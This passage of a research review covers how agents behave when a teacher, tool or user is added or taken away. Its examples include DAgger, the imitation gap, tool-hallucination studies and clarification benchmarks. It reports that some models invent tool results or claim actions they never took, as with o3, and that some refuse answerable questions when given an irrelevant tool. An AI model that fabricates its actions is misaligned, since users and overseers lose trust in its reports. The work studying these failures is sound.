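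If a learner makes one error in every thousand actions, the bound allows an extra cost of 0.4 in a task of 20 steps and 40 in a task of 200 steps. The allowed cost therefore grows a hundredfold when the task is ten times longer. If errors had no effect on later steps, the learner would average only 0.2 errors in the longer task.

Actual costs can be much lower than the bound, but some problems show this kind of growth. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts each item in a sequence from the one before it. In training, the program is given the correct previous item, but in the test it has to use its own previous prediction. With an error rate of 1 percent in training, the formula gives about 29 mistakes in a sequence of 100, instead of the one that might be expected.

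The bound only partly describes what happens when an agent can no longer ask questions. It applies to imitation learning, while the kitchen robots learned from rewards. It also assumes that the learner starts where the expert did and leaves the expert's path only through its own errors. The restaurant assistant is off that path from its first move because it can't ask for the date, so the bound doesn't apply to it, however well it copied the clerk.

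### Practising where the learner actually goes

Ross and colleagues propose a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. The expert first performs the task, and the learner trains on the recording. The learner then performs the task itself, and the expert labels every situation it reached with the action she would have taken. The developers add these labels to the earlier data, retrain the learner on all of it, and repeat the process. The expert can also take over some steps while the learner still performs poorly.

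DAgger changes the bound to

*J*(learner) ≤ *J*(expert) + *uT*ε′ + a constant.

Here ε′ is the lowest average error that any single policy of the learner's type can achieve across all the situations collected in training. The factor *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When the expert can recover within a few steps, *u* stays small and the extra cost grows in proportion to *T* instead of *T*². But if one wrong action can ruin everything that follows, *u* can be as large as *T*, and the guarantee is no better than before. The guarantee also requires more training rounds as *uT* grows, roughly in proportion.

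Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games. In a kart race on a floating track, ordinary imitation didn't improve with more laps by the human driver, because her laps were all alike and rarely showed how to recover. After 15 rounds of about one lap each, the kart trained with DAgger never fell off. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the expert always jumped well before an obstacle. The ordinary learner often got stuck against one because it had no example of how to get free. DAgger's learner got stuck too, but it then received labels for that position and learned to jump.

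DAgger helped less where earlier errors mattered less. In a test on handwritten words, the program used its guess for the previous letter to help read the next one, but most of its input was the image of the letter being read. Ordinary imitation got 83.6 percent of characters right, and DAgger got 85.5 percent.

DAgger's learner also has a teacher in training and none in the test, yet it learns to manage alone. The film bot received the teacher's reply before it answered and could use it as an input. In DAgger's simplest form, the learner chooses its own actions after the first round and the expert's choices only correct it later, so it never learns to rely on having the answer when it acts.

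Evidence from language models is mixed on whether errors multiply. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words, each with a number, and asked them to keep a running total as more words came in. The researchers planted wrong totals in the record of earlier turns. The more errors they planted, the less accurate the models were at the hundredth turn, although the record was equally long each time. Larger models had the same problem, but models that reason step by step before they reply didn't.

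Agents in *ASIWorld* (2026), a benchmark that tests survival in a simulated world, mostly recovered from errors that the software reported, though often after a lot of trial and error. They did worse when nothing told them that something was missing. For example, ten of the tested configurations completed every step of farming, but none of them cooked more than one basic type of meal. An agent that can no longer ask questions also loses the user's replies, which would often have revealed mistakes that the software doesn't report. If the agent books a steakhouse for a vegetarian, the booking system will accept the reservation as long as details such as the date are valid.

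### Copying a teacher who sees more

DAgger assumes the learner could make the expert's choices if it had enough examples. This assumption fails if the expert can see something the learner can't. Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020) call the resulting difference between the expert's policy and the learner's the "imitation gap" in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*.

Their clearest example is a game with at least three doors. The first door opens with a fixed code and has a reward of 1 behind it. One of the other doors hides a reward of 2, and all the rest hide a penalty of 2. The teacher knows where the good door is and opens it immediately. The good door changes from one round to the next, so to a learner without this knowledge the teacher seems to pick a random door and never the first one. If it copies her, its average reward with *N* doors is

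−2(*N* − 3)/(*N* − 1),

which is about −0.67 with four doors. It would do better to learn the code and take the sure reward of 1, but the teacher never demonstrates this.

Weihs and colleagues prove a general version of this. When several situations look the same to a perfect imitator, it chooses each action as often as the teacher does on average across them. Suppose the restaurant assistant copies a clerk who knows her regular customers. She sends the 30 percent of parties that include a vegetarian to a restaurant that suits them, and the rest to a steakhouse. The assistant can't tell the parties apart, so it learns to send each one to the vegetarian-friendly restaurant with 30 percent probability. It chooses wrongly for 42 percent of parties (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3), whereas always choosing the steakhouse would have been wrong for only 30 percent. The assistant has also never seen anyone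 ask about diet, because the clerk didn't need to.

Replies to questions can create a similar gap. While replies are available, the agent has more information, and training fits its policy to that information. Once the replies stop, the agent has to act on less information, using a policy that wasn't trained to make the best use of it.

Weihs and colleagues measured this effect by training agents to find a goal in the corner of a grid and varying how far the teacher and the learner could see. When both could see equally far, the learner's searches were nearly as short as possible for its range of vision. The searches became much longer when the teacher could see even slightly farther than the learner, but the largest differences in vision didn't always produce the worst learners.

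The proposed remedy, ADVISOR, trains an extra copy of the learner purely by imitation. The learner imitates the teacher where this copy can reproduce her action, and gives more weight to the reward where it can't. In the door game, ADVISOR earned the full reward of 1, against −0.59 for pure imitation and 0 for reinforcement learning alone, which never discovered the code. In a more realistic task, navigating to a given point in scanned buildings, ADVISOR succeeded in 88.2 percent of episodes, compared with 79.0 percent for reinforcement learning and 76.7 percent for imitation. In a search for objects, however, reinforcement learning had a slightly higher final success rate than ADVISOR, 31.6 percent against 29.9 percent. The imitation gap is a serious problem in games designed to show it, but its size varies in ordinary tasks.

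### When training never rewards a second look

An agent that learns from rewards has no teacher to copy, but it can still fail to learn that information is worth collecting. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters. It can look through the windows of the enclosures, which works 95 percent of the time in any zoo, or it can read a map at the entrance. In the zoos where it trains, it can learn to read every map perfectly, so looking through the windows wastes effort. In a new zoo, it may read the map correctly only 80 percent of the time. It should then look through the windows, but training has taught it not to.

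The map shows where the otters are, so formally nothing is hidden, but the robot is uncertain how to read it. Ghosh and colleagues treat this uncertainty as a hidden state of the world. The agent should assign a probability to every environment that is still possible given what it saw in training. Each test episode then resembles a game in which someone secretly draws one of these environments and the agent has to act without knowing which. They call this game an epistemic POMDP. "Epistemic" refers to the agent's lack of knowledge, and POMDP stands for partially observable Markov decision process, the framework for hidden states that Kaelbling and colleagues described. Ghosh and colleagues prove that a policy's expected reward in this game equals its expected reward in the test if the starting probabilities are right.

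The best policy for the game can look odd from the point of view of training. It may choose an action that isn't the best one in any of the possible environments. For example, it may look through windows even though reading the map correctly would always be better. It usually also needs memory, because what happens early in an episode is a clue to which environment the agent is in.

Ghosh and colleagues used pictures of clothes to show why an agent needs memory. The agent had to name the item, lost one point for each wrong guess, and kept guessing until it was right. An agent trained with a standard learning method named the training pictures correctly on its first guess. But when its first guess on a new picture was wrong, it repeated that guess for the rest of the episode. An agent that ruled out each wrong guess and tried the next most likely one did much better on new pictures and equally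 well on the training pictures. Training scores therefore couldn't be used to tell which agent would do better on new pictures.

They also built a practical method, LEEP, which trains four policies on different samples of the training levels and penalizes them for disagreeing. On four video games with 200 training levels each, LEEP clearly beat a standard method on new levels in three games and matched it in the fourth. When a maze game had only 50 training levels, the standard method got worse on new mazes as training continued and ended below its random starting point, a decline that LEEP avoided.

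None of these agents could ask anyone a question, but looking through a window serves the same purpose. If an agent can solve every training task without asking, a penalty for questions trains it never to ask, even in a new environment where it is more likely to make mistakes. The argument also applies to an agent whose teacher has left. The kitchen robot could still have turned around, tilted its view or moved closer to an object it was unsure about. But while the teacher was there, one question often provided the same information, and every extra step carried a small penalty, so the robot may never have learned how useful those other ways of looking were.

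### Which causes the experiments separate

The film bot gave only one answer, so errors couldn't build up over a series of actions, and its script ruled out wasted questions. That leaves unfamiliar inputs and unlearned skills as possible explanations. The half-asker's good results fit both, because its training included dialogues without replies, which made those inputs familiar and gave it practice at answering alone.

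The grid experiment also doesn't separate these two causes, but it largely excludes the effect of accumulated errors, because Kolb and colleagues scored each move separately against the expert's. A better test would have replaced the message with one that was familiar to the agent but carried no information, such as one of the nine messages picked at random. Even a random message could mislead an agent that had learned to obey the guide.

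The kitchen experiment can't separate the causes. Without its teacher, the always-helped robot had unfamiliar inputs, may have lacked skills that the never-helped robot had, and had hundreds of steps in which errors could build up. Zhang and colleagues also don't explain what a question returned when the teacher was absent, so the robot may have used some of its 500 steps on unanswered questions. Counting those questions would show whether it did. To test for accumulated errors, the researchers could have the never-helped robot start the search and the always-helped robot take over halfway. If the second robot still failed from a good position, its own earlier mistakes couldn't be the reason.

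## Do language models fail in the same way when tools or questions are removed?

The film bot and the kitchen robot were small networks trained only on one narrow task. Most current agents are language models, which train on huge amounts of text before they learn to use tools or question users. Some of these models also behave worse when a tool is missing, but a common failure is making up the tool's reply, which the film bot could not do. The evidence for a general collapse in performance is weak. One model that had learned to ask questions did as well as before on ordinary quiz questions when it had to answer them directly.

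### How a model calls a tool or asks a user

A language model produces only text, so it calls a tool by writing a request for other software to carry out. The developer's program gives the model a list of tools, with each tool's name, purpose and required inputs. To use a tool, the model writes the tool's name and inputs in a fixed format. The program detects the request, runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and lets the model continue.

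A question to the user can work the same way. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* presents CIGAsk, a training method in which the model labels its questions as questions. The program then passes the turn to the user or, during training, to a user simulator.

Developers can cut off a language model's access to help by deleting the tool from its list, listing only irrelevant tools, or requiring an immediate answer. The model can still write a request and then write the reply itself. This sometimes happens even when a user is available. When CIGAsk was tested without its reward for asking at the right time, the share of questions that failed roughly doubled. In one of the two main kinds of failure, the model asked a question and answered it without waiting for the simulated user.

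A test without tools therefore has to measure both how well the model does tasks it can manage alone and whether it reports that it can't do the others.

### Inventing a tool that isn't there

In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) tested whether models admit that a tool is missing. They had ChatGPT-4o write two requests for each of 296 tools from an existing safety benchmark. In the first test, the user asks for a tool by name, but the model has no tools. In the second, the user describes a task and the only tool listed is irrelevant, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. Human reviewers removed any request that a model could partly answer from memory. A second language model then judged each reply. It marked a reply as a failure, which the paper calls tool hallucination, if the tested model invented a tool, used the irrelevant one, or stated an answer it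 had no way of knowing.

When a user asked for the address of the Blue Elephant Restaurant, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, claimed to have used the tool and gave the address as 123 Delicious St, Foodville, USA. The same model replied to a request for reviews of another restaurant that it had no such tool, and explained where to look.

Yin and colleagues then trained this model further with reinforcement learning on artificial tasks that required tools. One version called tools directly, and another had to write out its reasoning before each call. The table also includes two attempts to repair the second version.

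| Model | Tool hallucination, no tools listed | Tool hallucination, irrelevant tool listed | Reward on tasks with the right tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tool training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Trained to call tools directly | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Trained to reason, then call | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |
| Reasoning version, told not to use unlisted tools | 87.5% | 98.9% | 0.44 |
| Reasoning version, trained further on missing tools | 55.8% | 71.4% | 0.34 |

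The first three rows compare training regimes, so they can show how training affects results on a test with different rules. Practice with tools made the model better at using them but also more likely to invent them when they were missing. This loss differs from the film bot's because the versions of the model varied in how often they replied that they couldn't help, not in accuracy. No version could have been more accurate than another, since every request in the test was impossible without its tool, as in the film bot's tasks where the researchers had hidden the answer.

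The 100 percent figure probably exaggerates the effect of training, because that test's instructions explained how to call functions and told the model to do so if needed. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had no extra training from Yin and colleagues, failed 99.7 percent of the time under the same conditions.

Yin and colleagues argue that reasoning, more than tool training, causes the problem. In a separate experiment, they trained the original model only on school mathematics problems, without tools, and tool hallucination still rose as training went on. Because this version had no tools during training, losing them can't be the whole explanation.

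Their other argument is the large gap between the two tool-trained versions, which differed only in whether they had to reason first. This is weaker evidence because the reasoning version also learned much more, with its reward rising by 0.23 compared with 0.06 for the direct version. If tool hallucination had increased in proportion to reward, the extra learning would account for roughly 25 of the 55 points by which it rose without tools. Reasoning could account for the rest.

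They also tested pairs of existing models from several developers. With no tools listed, Kimi-K2 failed on 1.0 percent of requests and its reasoning version on 4.4 percent. For DeepSeek's V3 and its reasoning model R1, the rates were 10.8 and 17.6 percent. The reasoning model failed more often in every pair, but the paired models may differ in many ways besides reasoning. Judging by these results, a failure rate of 90 percent is far from typical.

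Of the two repairs, the instruction barely helped. For the other, the researchers trained the model on pairs of replies, in which the preferred reply admitted that the tool was missing or, if it was available, called it correctly. Tool hallucination fell by about a third, but the model lost nearly half of the reward it had gained from tool training. The film bot's half-asker, which also trained on both situations, lost much less, perhaps because its training included both from the start, whereas this model was trained on missing tools only after it had learned to use tools.

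### The same tool under another name

In some tests, a suitable tool is still available but looks different. In *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Qi, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested two models on about 1,000 requests, trying each request with a standard tool list and five altered ones. The alterations included new names, new descriptions and added decoys, but every list contained a tool that could do the job. Llama-3.1-8B chose a wrong or nonexistent tool for 22.8 percent of requests with the standard list, and for 50.4 percent when an equivalent tool with a different name replaced the right one.

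Five published methods for reducing such errors, all tuned on the standard list, reduced errors on that list but increased them on most of the altered ones. Three of the methods retrain the model, so comparing their results with the original model's compares training regimes. The other two adjust the model's internal activity while it runs. One of the retraining methods, Gorilla, lowered Llama's error rate from 22.8 to 13.2 percent on the standard list but raised it from 50.4 to 58.9 percent when the tool had a new name. Averaged over the six lists, the five methods raised error rates by only 0.1 to 2.0 percentage points, so they mainly moved errors from the familiar list to unfamiliar ones.

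To find out why, Qi and colleagues withheld the tool list and had six models write a call for each request ten times. Models named their favorite tool in an average of 61 to 78 percent of attempts, depending on the model. They rarely made errors when the real list contained that tool, but when it had an equivalent under another name, stronger preferences led to more errors. The five methods strengthened these preferences.

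This looks more like a habit than a missing skill. The researchers' remedy, EscapeGuard, supports that reading because it doesn't retrain the model. It estimates when the model's preference conflicts with the list and, in those cases, increases the model's attention to the list. EscapeGuard reduced Llama's error rate for renamed tools from 50.4 to 8.6 percent, so the model was evidently able to choose the right tool.

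### Invented actions in o3

A much more capable model, OpenAI's o3, has also produced false reports of using tools. OpenAI trained o3 to reason through large-scale reinforcement learning. In 2025, the research group Transluce tested a pre-release version and found that its responses described actions it hadn't taken while working on a task. Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3*, a commentary on the model, suggests that o3 may have been rewarded for successful tool calls in training, and that some of those calls may have been fake.

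A change of rules could also explain these claims, if o3 had tools in training but not when it made them. Both explanations are hypotheses. Transluce examined only one model, and a proper test would need a second version of o3 trained without tools.

### A model that learned to ask and could still answer

CIGAsk, which also used a 7B Qwen2.5 model, provides the best evidence against a general collapse. After training on about 1,300 example conversations that contained clarifying questions, the model still never asked one. CIGAsk then applied reinforcement learning. The model gained 0.3 for asking when the user's request was ambiguous, and lost 0.3 for not asking in that case or for asking when the request was clear. It received a further reward if the user's reply made the right answer more probable according to a fixed copy of the model, and a penalty for drifting far from that copy.

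The main training set consisted of questions about financial reports, such as one that asks for a figure without giving the year. After training, the model asked for clarification on 87.3 percent of ambiguous questions and 26.0 percent of clear ones.

The researchers then made it answer directly on two sets of general-knowledge questions that it hadn't trained on. They scored answers by F1, which measures how many words an answer shares with the correct one and is 100 for a perfect match. The model scored 56.2 on TriviaQA and 25.9 on NQ Open, compared with 54.0 and 25.1 for the original Qwen model. When it was free to ask, it did so on 5.6 percent of the TriviaQA questions and 9.4 percent of the NQ Open ones. Some of its questions were sensible, such as asking which year the user meant by "who won oscar for best director this month".

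This experiment compares a model trained to ask with the same model before that training, so it could have revealed a mismatch loss, but none appeared. The researchers used 500 test questions and a single training run, so the trained model's small lead may be due to chance. A collapse like the always-helped kitchen robot's would still have been obvious.

The test was fairly easy, however, because the model answered more than 90 percent of these questions directly even when it could ask, so a ban on asking took little away from it. A more revealing test would forbid clarifying questions on the ambiguous financial requests, where the model had learned to rely on them. The model had also practised answering without asking, since 84 percent of the financial questions were clear, and in this respect it was more like the film bot's half-asker than the always-asker.

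### When taking a tool away helps

Some models do better without a tool. Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Get in the Way*, wrote 500 questions that models can answer from memory, and asked each one with and without a related but useless tool. For example, they asked which planet is closest to the Sun while the model had a tool for looking up current astronomical data. Six models answered 98.2 percent of the questions correctly without a tool and 63.5 percent with one.

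| Model | Right answers, no tool | Right answers, unneeded tool | Called the unneeded tool | Right answers, unneeded tool and extra instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 99.4% | 23.4% | 7.8% | 64.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6% | 59.4% | 19.4% | 93.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 65.6% | 26.0% | 93.4% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 95.8% | 94.6% | 2.4% | 95.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 99.6% | 100.0% | 16.0% | 97.6% |
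| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.8% | 38.0% | 76.0% | 83.6% |

Llama usually called the tool, but Flash-Lite seldom did. In one case, Flash-Lite correctly identified an anemometer, the instrument that measures wind speed, when it had no tools. When it had a weather tool, it replied that it could only provide weather information.

The last column shows the results after the researchers added a short instruction explaining that tools were optional and didn't limit the questions a model could answer. The average rose from 63.5 to 88.0 percent, which suggests that the models still had the knowledge but had misinterpreted the task. However, the instruction also made GPT-OSS 20B less likely to call a tool on questions that needed one, with the rate falling from 94.4 to 72.4 percent.

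All six models were finished products, and the study doesn't compare ways of training them, so it can't show whether a mismatch with training caused the problem. It does show that measuring a model's dependence on a tool by how far its score drops without the tool can be misleading. If the tool was suppressing answers, removing it may raise the score, which could hide any harm from training with tools. The exact percentages are less certain than the overall pattern, because Paturi and colleagues asked each question once per condition and used a Gemini model to mark the answers.

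Needless calls are also common in some models and almost absent in others. In *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026), 250 of the 1,000 tasks needed no tool. Llama-3.1-8B called one in 98.4 percent of these tasks and Llama-3.1-70B in 77.7 percent, while none of the other 17 models in the main comparison did so in more than 1.6 percent. Qwen2.5-72B, which is about as large as the bigger Llama model, never did, so size can't explain the difference. Soni suggests that training does, but he too compared only finished models.

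Two other models, Mistral-7B and GLM-4-9B, made no valid tool calls in the 750 tasks that required one, although the tools were available. Some of their answers still cited a tool by name and gave plausible figures. The evidence is clearer for GLM-4-9B, because the software that reads tool calls may have missed some of Mistral-7B's. A model may therefore invent a tool's result even when the tool is available, so an invented result does not prove that the model is missing a tool it had in training.

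### What pretraining may protect

Language models learn to predict text from a very large collection before they learn to use tools. This stage, called pretraining, may explain why CIGAsk's model didn't collapse. The kitchen robot had to learn to see, move and search while its teacher was helping, but a language model can answer many questions before it has a tool or a user to consult. Conversations without tools are also familiar to it. Pretraining should therefore weaken both likely causes of the film bot's loss, unfamiliar inputs and unlearned skills. This is an inference, because none of these studies trained the same network with and without pretraining.

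The tool-trained model in *The Reasoning Trap* (Yin et al.) partly fits this explanation. Its scores on two instruction-following tests fell only slightly, from 62.4 to 59.8 and from 60.8 to 59.4, but it invented tools in 90 percent of cases despite its pretraining. Pretraining may preserve what a model can do while later training changes when it calls a tool or asks a question.

Later training may weaken even skills it doesn't involve. Yin and colleagues compared the model's internal activity before and after its mathematics training, on a scale where 1 means identical. The similarity stayed above 0.9 for mathematics problems but fell below 0.75 in some layers for requests that involved tools. Tool training, however, changed the activity by about the same amount for both kinds of input, so this measure alone can't predict which behaviour will get worse.

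CIGAsk's model and the tool-trained model had similar starting points, and both training methods penalized drifting from the original model, so the mix of training tasks is a more promising explanation for their different results. Every task in the tool training required a tool, so the model never saw a case where making no call was right. Most of CIGAsk's financial questions needed no clarification, and a needless question reduced the model's reward. The tests also differed. CIGAsk's model was given quiz questions that a model might be able to answer, while the tool-trained model was given requests that no model could fulfil. Giving the tool-trained model the quiz questions would show whether it had lost any knowledge or had only learned to pretend.

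## Do agents trained to work alone ask when they are allowed to?

An agent may also face the opposite change, where questions were unavailable or unrewarded in training but it is free to ask them in the test. The film bot that trained without questions and was tested with them can't show whether such an agent would ask, because a script asked the questions for it. Current language models have to decide for themselves whether to ask, and they ask too little. The best models pass fewer than a third of the tasks on a benchmark where an agent can rarely finish a task without asking. Further training makes models ask far more often, but there is little evidence about why they ask so little without it.

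### Why complete tasks give no credit for asking

If every request in the restaurant assistant's training is complete, a penalty for questions trains it never to ask, just as the robot zookeeper learned not to look through windows. Without a penalty, asking doesn't change the reward, so training gives the assistant no reason to ask.

Leaving details out of the requests doesn't teach the assistant to ask if there is nobody to ask. The assistant then does best by always picking the steakhouse, so training strengthens that guess. Asking about diet would earn more reward once a user is available, but the assistant had no chance to learn this in training.

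Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, criticize common benchmarks for a similar reason. SWE-Bench, which tests software repair, and BIRD, which tests database queries, supply full instructions and score only the result. If a requirement were missing, an agent that guessed it correctly would score as well as one that asked.

### Coding and database tasks with hidden gaps

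Researchers at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluations to AI developers, built HiL-Bench to test whether agents notice when they need to ask. Its 300 tasks consist of 150 repairs to real software and 150 questions that the agent must turn into database queries. In each task, annotators removed three to five necessary pieces of information, or made them ambiguous or contradictory. One database question is about quick pit stops, but nothing defines "quick". Another is about schools in northern California but names schools in southern California. The annotators could only use gaps that an agent couldn't fill by searching or guessing, so they couldn't leave out common defaults such as port 8080.

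Agents can notice many of the gaps only after they start work. Claude Opus 4.6 found 63 percent of the gaps in the database tasks when it could explore the database, but 11 percent when it had only the task description and the chance to ask.

The agent asks by calling a tool named ask_human. A Llama model compares the question with a list of the task's gaps and returns the missing fact if the question targets one of them, or "irrelevant question" if it doesn't. A very general question gets no answer, and a question about two gaps gets at most one answer. According to Scale AI's public leaderboard, *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, every agent is told in its instructions that a knowledgeable person is available and that it should ask about anything it can't work out.

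Each model attempts the tasks under three conditions: with information missing and nobody to ask, with information missing but the ask_human tool available, and with all the information supplied at the start. It passes a task if at least one of three attempts is right. Elfeki and colleagues kept only tasks that their reference models passed at most 5 percent of the time when they couldn't ask, and that at least one model passed about 90 percent of the time with full information.

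They also score the questions themselves. Precision, *P*, is the share of the agent's questions that target a gap, and recall, *R*, is the share of the gaps that it successfully asks about. Ask-F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

Ask-F1 = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*).

Suppose a task has five gaps, and an agent asks 50 questions, four of which each find a different gap. Its precision is 8 percent and its recall is 80 percent, so its Ask-F1 is 2 × 0.08 × 0.80/0.88, or 14.5 percent. The ordinary average of the two is 44 percent. Ask-F1 doesn't include the asking cost, so it measures whether questions found gaps, but not whether the answers were worth the interruption.

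| Model and tasks | Passed with full information | Passed when it could ask | Gaps found | Questions on target | Ask-F1 | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, database | 91% | 39% | 61% | 54% | 57% | 4.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, database | 89% | 35% | 59% | 36% | 44% | 6.6 |
| GPT-5.4, database | 86% | 17% | 23% | 54% | 32% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, database | 87% | 5% | 14% | 55% | 22% | 1.0 |
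| Claude Opus 4.6, coding | 69% | 9% | 35% | 26% | 30% | 4.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, coding | 88% | 5% | 36% | 48% | 41% | 2.7 |
| GPT-5.4, coding | 64% | 1% | 27% | 52% | 36% | 1.8 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, coding | 72% | 2% | 24% | 57% | 33% | 1.5 |

The paper gives two sets of scores for agents that could ask questions. The table uses its full leaderboard, where Claude Opus 4.6 passes 39 percent of database tasks and 9 percent of coding tasks. The paper's main results give 38 and 12 percent. The leaderboard is more credible because it fits the published number of questions per task. GPT-5.3-Codex asked one question per database task, and each task had about four gaps. If 55 percent of its questions were on target, it found about 14 percent of the gaps, which matches the leaderboard. In the main results, 25 percent of its questions were on target, which would mean it found only about 6 percent of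 the gaps, but the reported figure is 15 percent.

Elfeki and colleagues attribute the fall from 91 to 39 percent to poor judgment about when to ask. That explains part of it, but the scoring makes the fall steeper because one unfilled gap is enough to fail a task. An agent with a 61 percent chance of finding each of four gaps would find all four in about 14 percent of attempts and succeed at least once in three attempts 36 percent of the time, close to Claude's actual score of 39 percent. This calculation is rough. It gives less than 1 percent for GPT-5.4, which passed 17 percent, so that model's chances of finding a gap must have varied a lot between tasks.

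The models failed in different ways. The two GPT models asked fewer than two questions per task and usually went ahead on a wrong assumption. Gemini asked 6.6 questions per database task, but most were off target. Elfeki and colleagues also conclude that Claude notices when it is stuck but doesn't act on it, because in 9 of 20 failures of one class (45 percent), it admitted the problem in its written reasoning and then submitted an answer anyway. All 20 came from the condition in which Claude had nobody to ask. With the ask_human tool, it did the same in 8 of another 20 (40 percent). The pattern may be real, but both samples are small.

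GPT-5.5, a newer model on the paper's leaderboard, found 55 percent of the gaps in coding tasks and passed 32 percent of the tasks, whereas GPT-5.4 had passed 1 percent. On database tasks it passed 27 percent, fewer than Claude Opus 4.6. Across both kinds of task, GPT-5.5 passed 29 percent, Claude Opus 4.7 passed 27 percent and Claude Opus 4.6 passed 24 percent. Scale AI gives a margin of about five points either way for the two Claude models, so this ranking could easily change if the test were repeated.

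In a later post, Trinh, Luu and colleagues also put the ceiling at around 30 percent. The first results all came from SWE-Agent, a program that connects a model to its tools. Products such as Claude Code and Codex do this differently, which may affect how often the models ask.

### Ordinary requests to a chat assistant

In HiL-Bench, the instructions encourage the agent to ask. Chat assistants without such instructions ask even less. In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) took complete requests that people had sent to a commercial AI assistant and removed information in two stages. One example asks for a summary of an article in five bullet points, focused on the economic implications. The first stage removed the goal, so the user asked the assistant to "work on" the article but still wanted five bullet points about economics. The second stage left only "Help me work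 on this article".

The researchers tested seven models on 250 requests in each version. When only the goal was missing, the models asked a question in 0.8 to 8.8 percent of cases. When most of the details were missing too, they asked in 1.2 to 10.8 percent. Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma3-27B, which the researchers later trained as their main examples, asked in less than 3 percent of cases in each version.

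Two human judges thought that at least 96 percent of a sample of these requests called for a question. But the judges saw the complete version of each request next to the vague one, so they knew what was missing. A model asked to "work on" an article in five bullet points, for example, can reasonably guess that the user wants a summary.

The quality of the answers is a better guide to whether the models should have asked. The researchers scored how well each answer covered what the user had wanted, from 0 to 1, with deductions for unsupported assumptions. Qwen scored 0.58 on complete requests, 0.49 when the goal was missing and 0.38 when most of the details were missing too. Guessing therefore lowered the score more than twice as much in the last case as when only the goal was missing, but Qwen asked almost as rarely, in 2.0 percent of cases compared with 1.6 percent.

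### What practice at asking changes

Zhang, Bao and colleagues tried to change this with an instruction and with two kinds of training. The table gives their results for Qwen.

| Version of Qwen3.5-27B | Asked, goal missing | Asked, most details missing | Asked, nothing missing | Answer score, goal missing | Answer score, most details missing | Answer score, nothing missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
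| Original | 1.6% | 2.0% | 1.6% | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| Instructed to ask | 38.4% | 47.2% | 42.8% | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Trained to imitate good dialogues | 82.0% | 85.6% | 6.4% | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Trained with DialogGRPO | 88.4% | 91.2% | 5.2% | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.74 |

The instruction made Qwen more likely to ask, but Qwen asked about as often when nothing was missing as when something was. The instruction therefore didn't reveal any hidden judgment about when to ask, although the researchers take its effect as evidence that Qwen could already ask well but was suppressing the ability.

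DialogGRPO, their main method, uses dialogues prepared in advance. At each point in a dialogue, a stronger language model that knows what is missing proposes several questions, and a simulated user answers them. Each useful question gets a reward of

*r* = *Q* + α × (number of new facts, up to a limit).

*Q* is the average result of several possible continuations of the dialogue, where a continuation's result is the score of its final answer minus a small penalty per turn. A question whose reward is *A* standard deviations above the average for questions proposed at the same point gets a training weight of exp(*A*/β). A smaller β makes training favor the best questions more strongly.

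Zhang, Bao and colleagues argue that this comparison keeps the model from asking needless questions because it discourages asking when every possible question is nearly useless. By their formula, though, equally useless questions all have *A* = 0 and a weight of 1, so training still makes each of them more likely. The simpler training on good dialogues, which makes no such comparison, also held needless questions to 6.4 percent. The model more likely learns to avoid needless questions from the prepared dialogues, in which the assistant stops asking once it has enough information.

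Not all of the improvement in answers comes from asking. With DialogGRPO, Qwen's answer score rose by 0.16 on complete requests, although the model asked in only 5.2 percent of cases. When the goal was missing, the score rose by about the same amount, 0.15. The gain was clearly larger, at 0.29, only when most of the details were missing, and the users' replies probably account for much of that difference.

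Elfeki and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train one copy of Qwen3 32B on 120 database tasks and another on 120 coding tasks, and kept 30 tasks of each kind for testing. The model earned 0.3 for each question that targeted a gap in the task and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end, it also earned a reward equal to the fraction of the task's gaps it had asked about. No part of the reward depended on solving the task.

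For a task with four gaps, finding one more is worth 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55. The incentive to ask is therefore strong, because a question with probability *p* of finding a new gap is worth asking when 0.55*p* > 0.1(1 − *p*), or when *p* is above about 15 percent.

*HiL-Bench* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), a post about the benchmark, reports that Ask-F1 rose by 28 points on database tasks and 17 points on coding tasks. Both precision and recall improved, so the model wasn't just asking more questions at random. It also passed more tasks, but with 30 test tasks of each kind, one task changes the pass rate by more than three points.

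### How far the habit carries over

In HiL-Bench, the copy trained only on database tasks also asked better questions in coding tasks, and the copy trained on coding improved on database tasks. Each copy improved more on the kind of task it had practised. Elfeki and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to recognize uncertainty that it couldn't resolve alone.

The model could also have improved on both kinds of task by learning to expect several gaps and ask narrow questions. Every training and test task had three to five gaps, and the ask_human tool judged questions the same way throughout. Testing the model on tasks with no gaps would show whether it had also learned when not to ask.

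Zhang, Bao and colleagues tested their trained models on two existing datasets without further training. One of them, AmbigQA, contains factual questions, some of which have more than one valid interpretation. On those ambiguous questions, DialogGRPO raised Qwen's rate of asking from 1.1 to 16.3 percent and Gemma's from 1.1 to 34.4 percent. GPT-5.4, which had no such training, asked 5.1 percent of the time. Some of the tendency to ask clearly transferred, but most of it didn't, since Qwen had asked about 90 percent of the time on the vague requests it was trained for.

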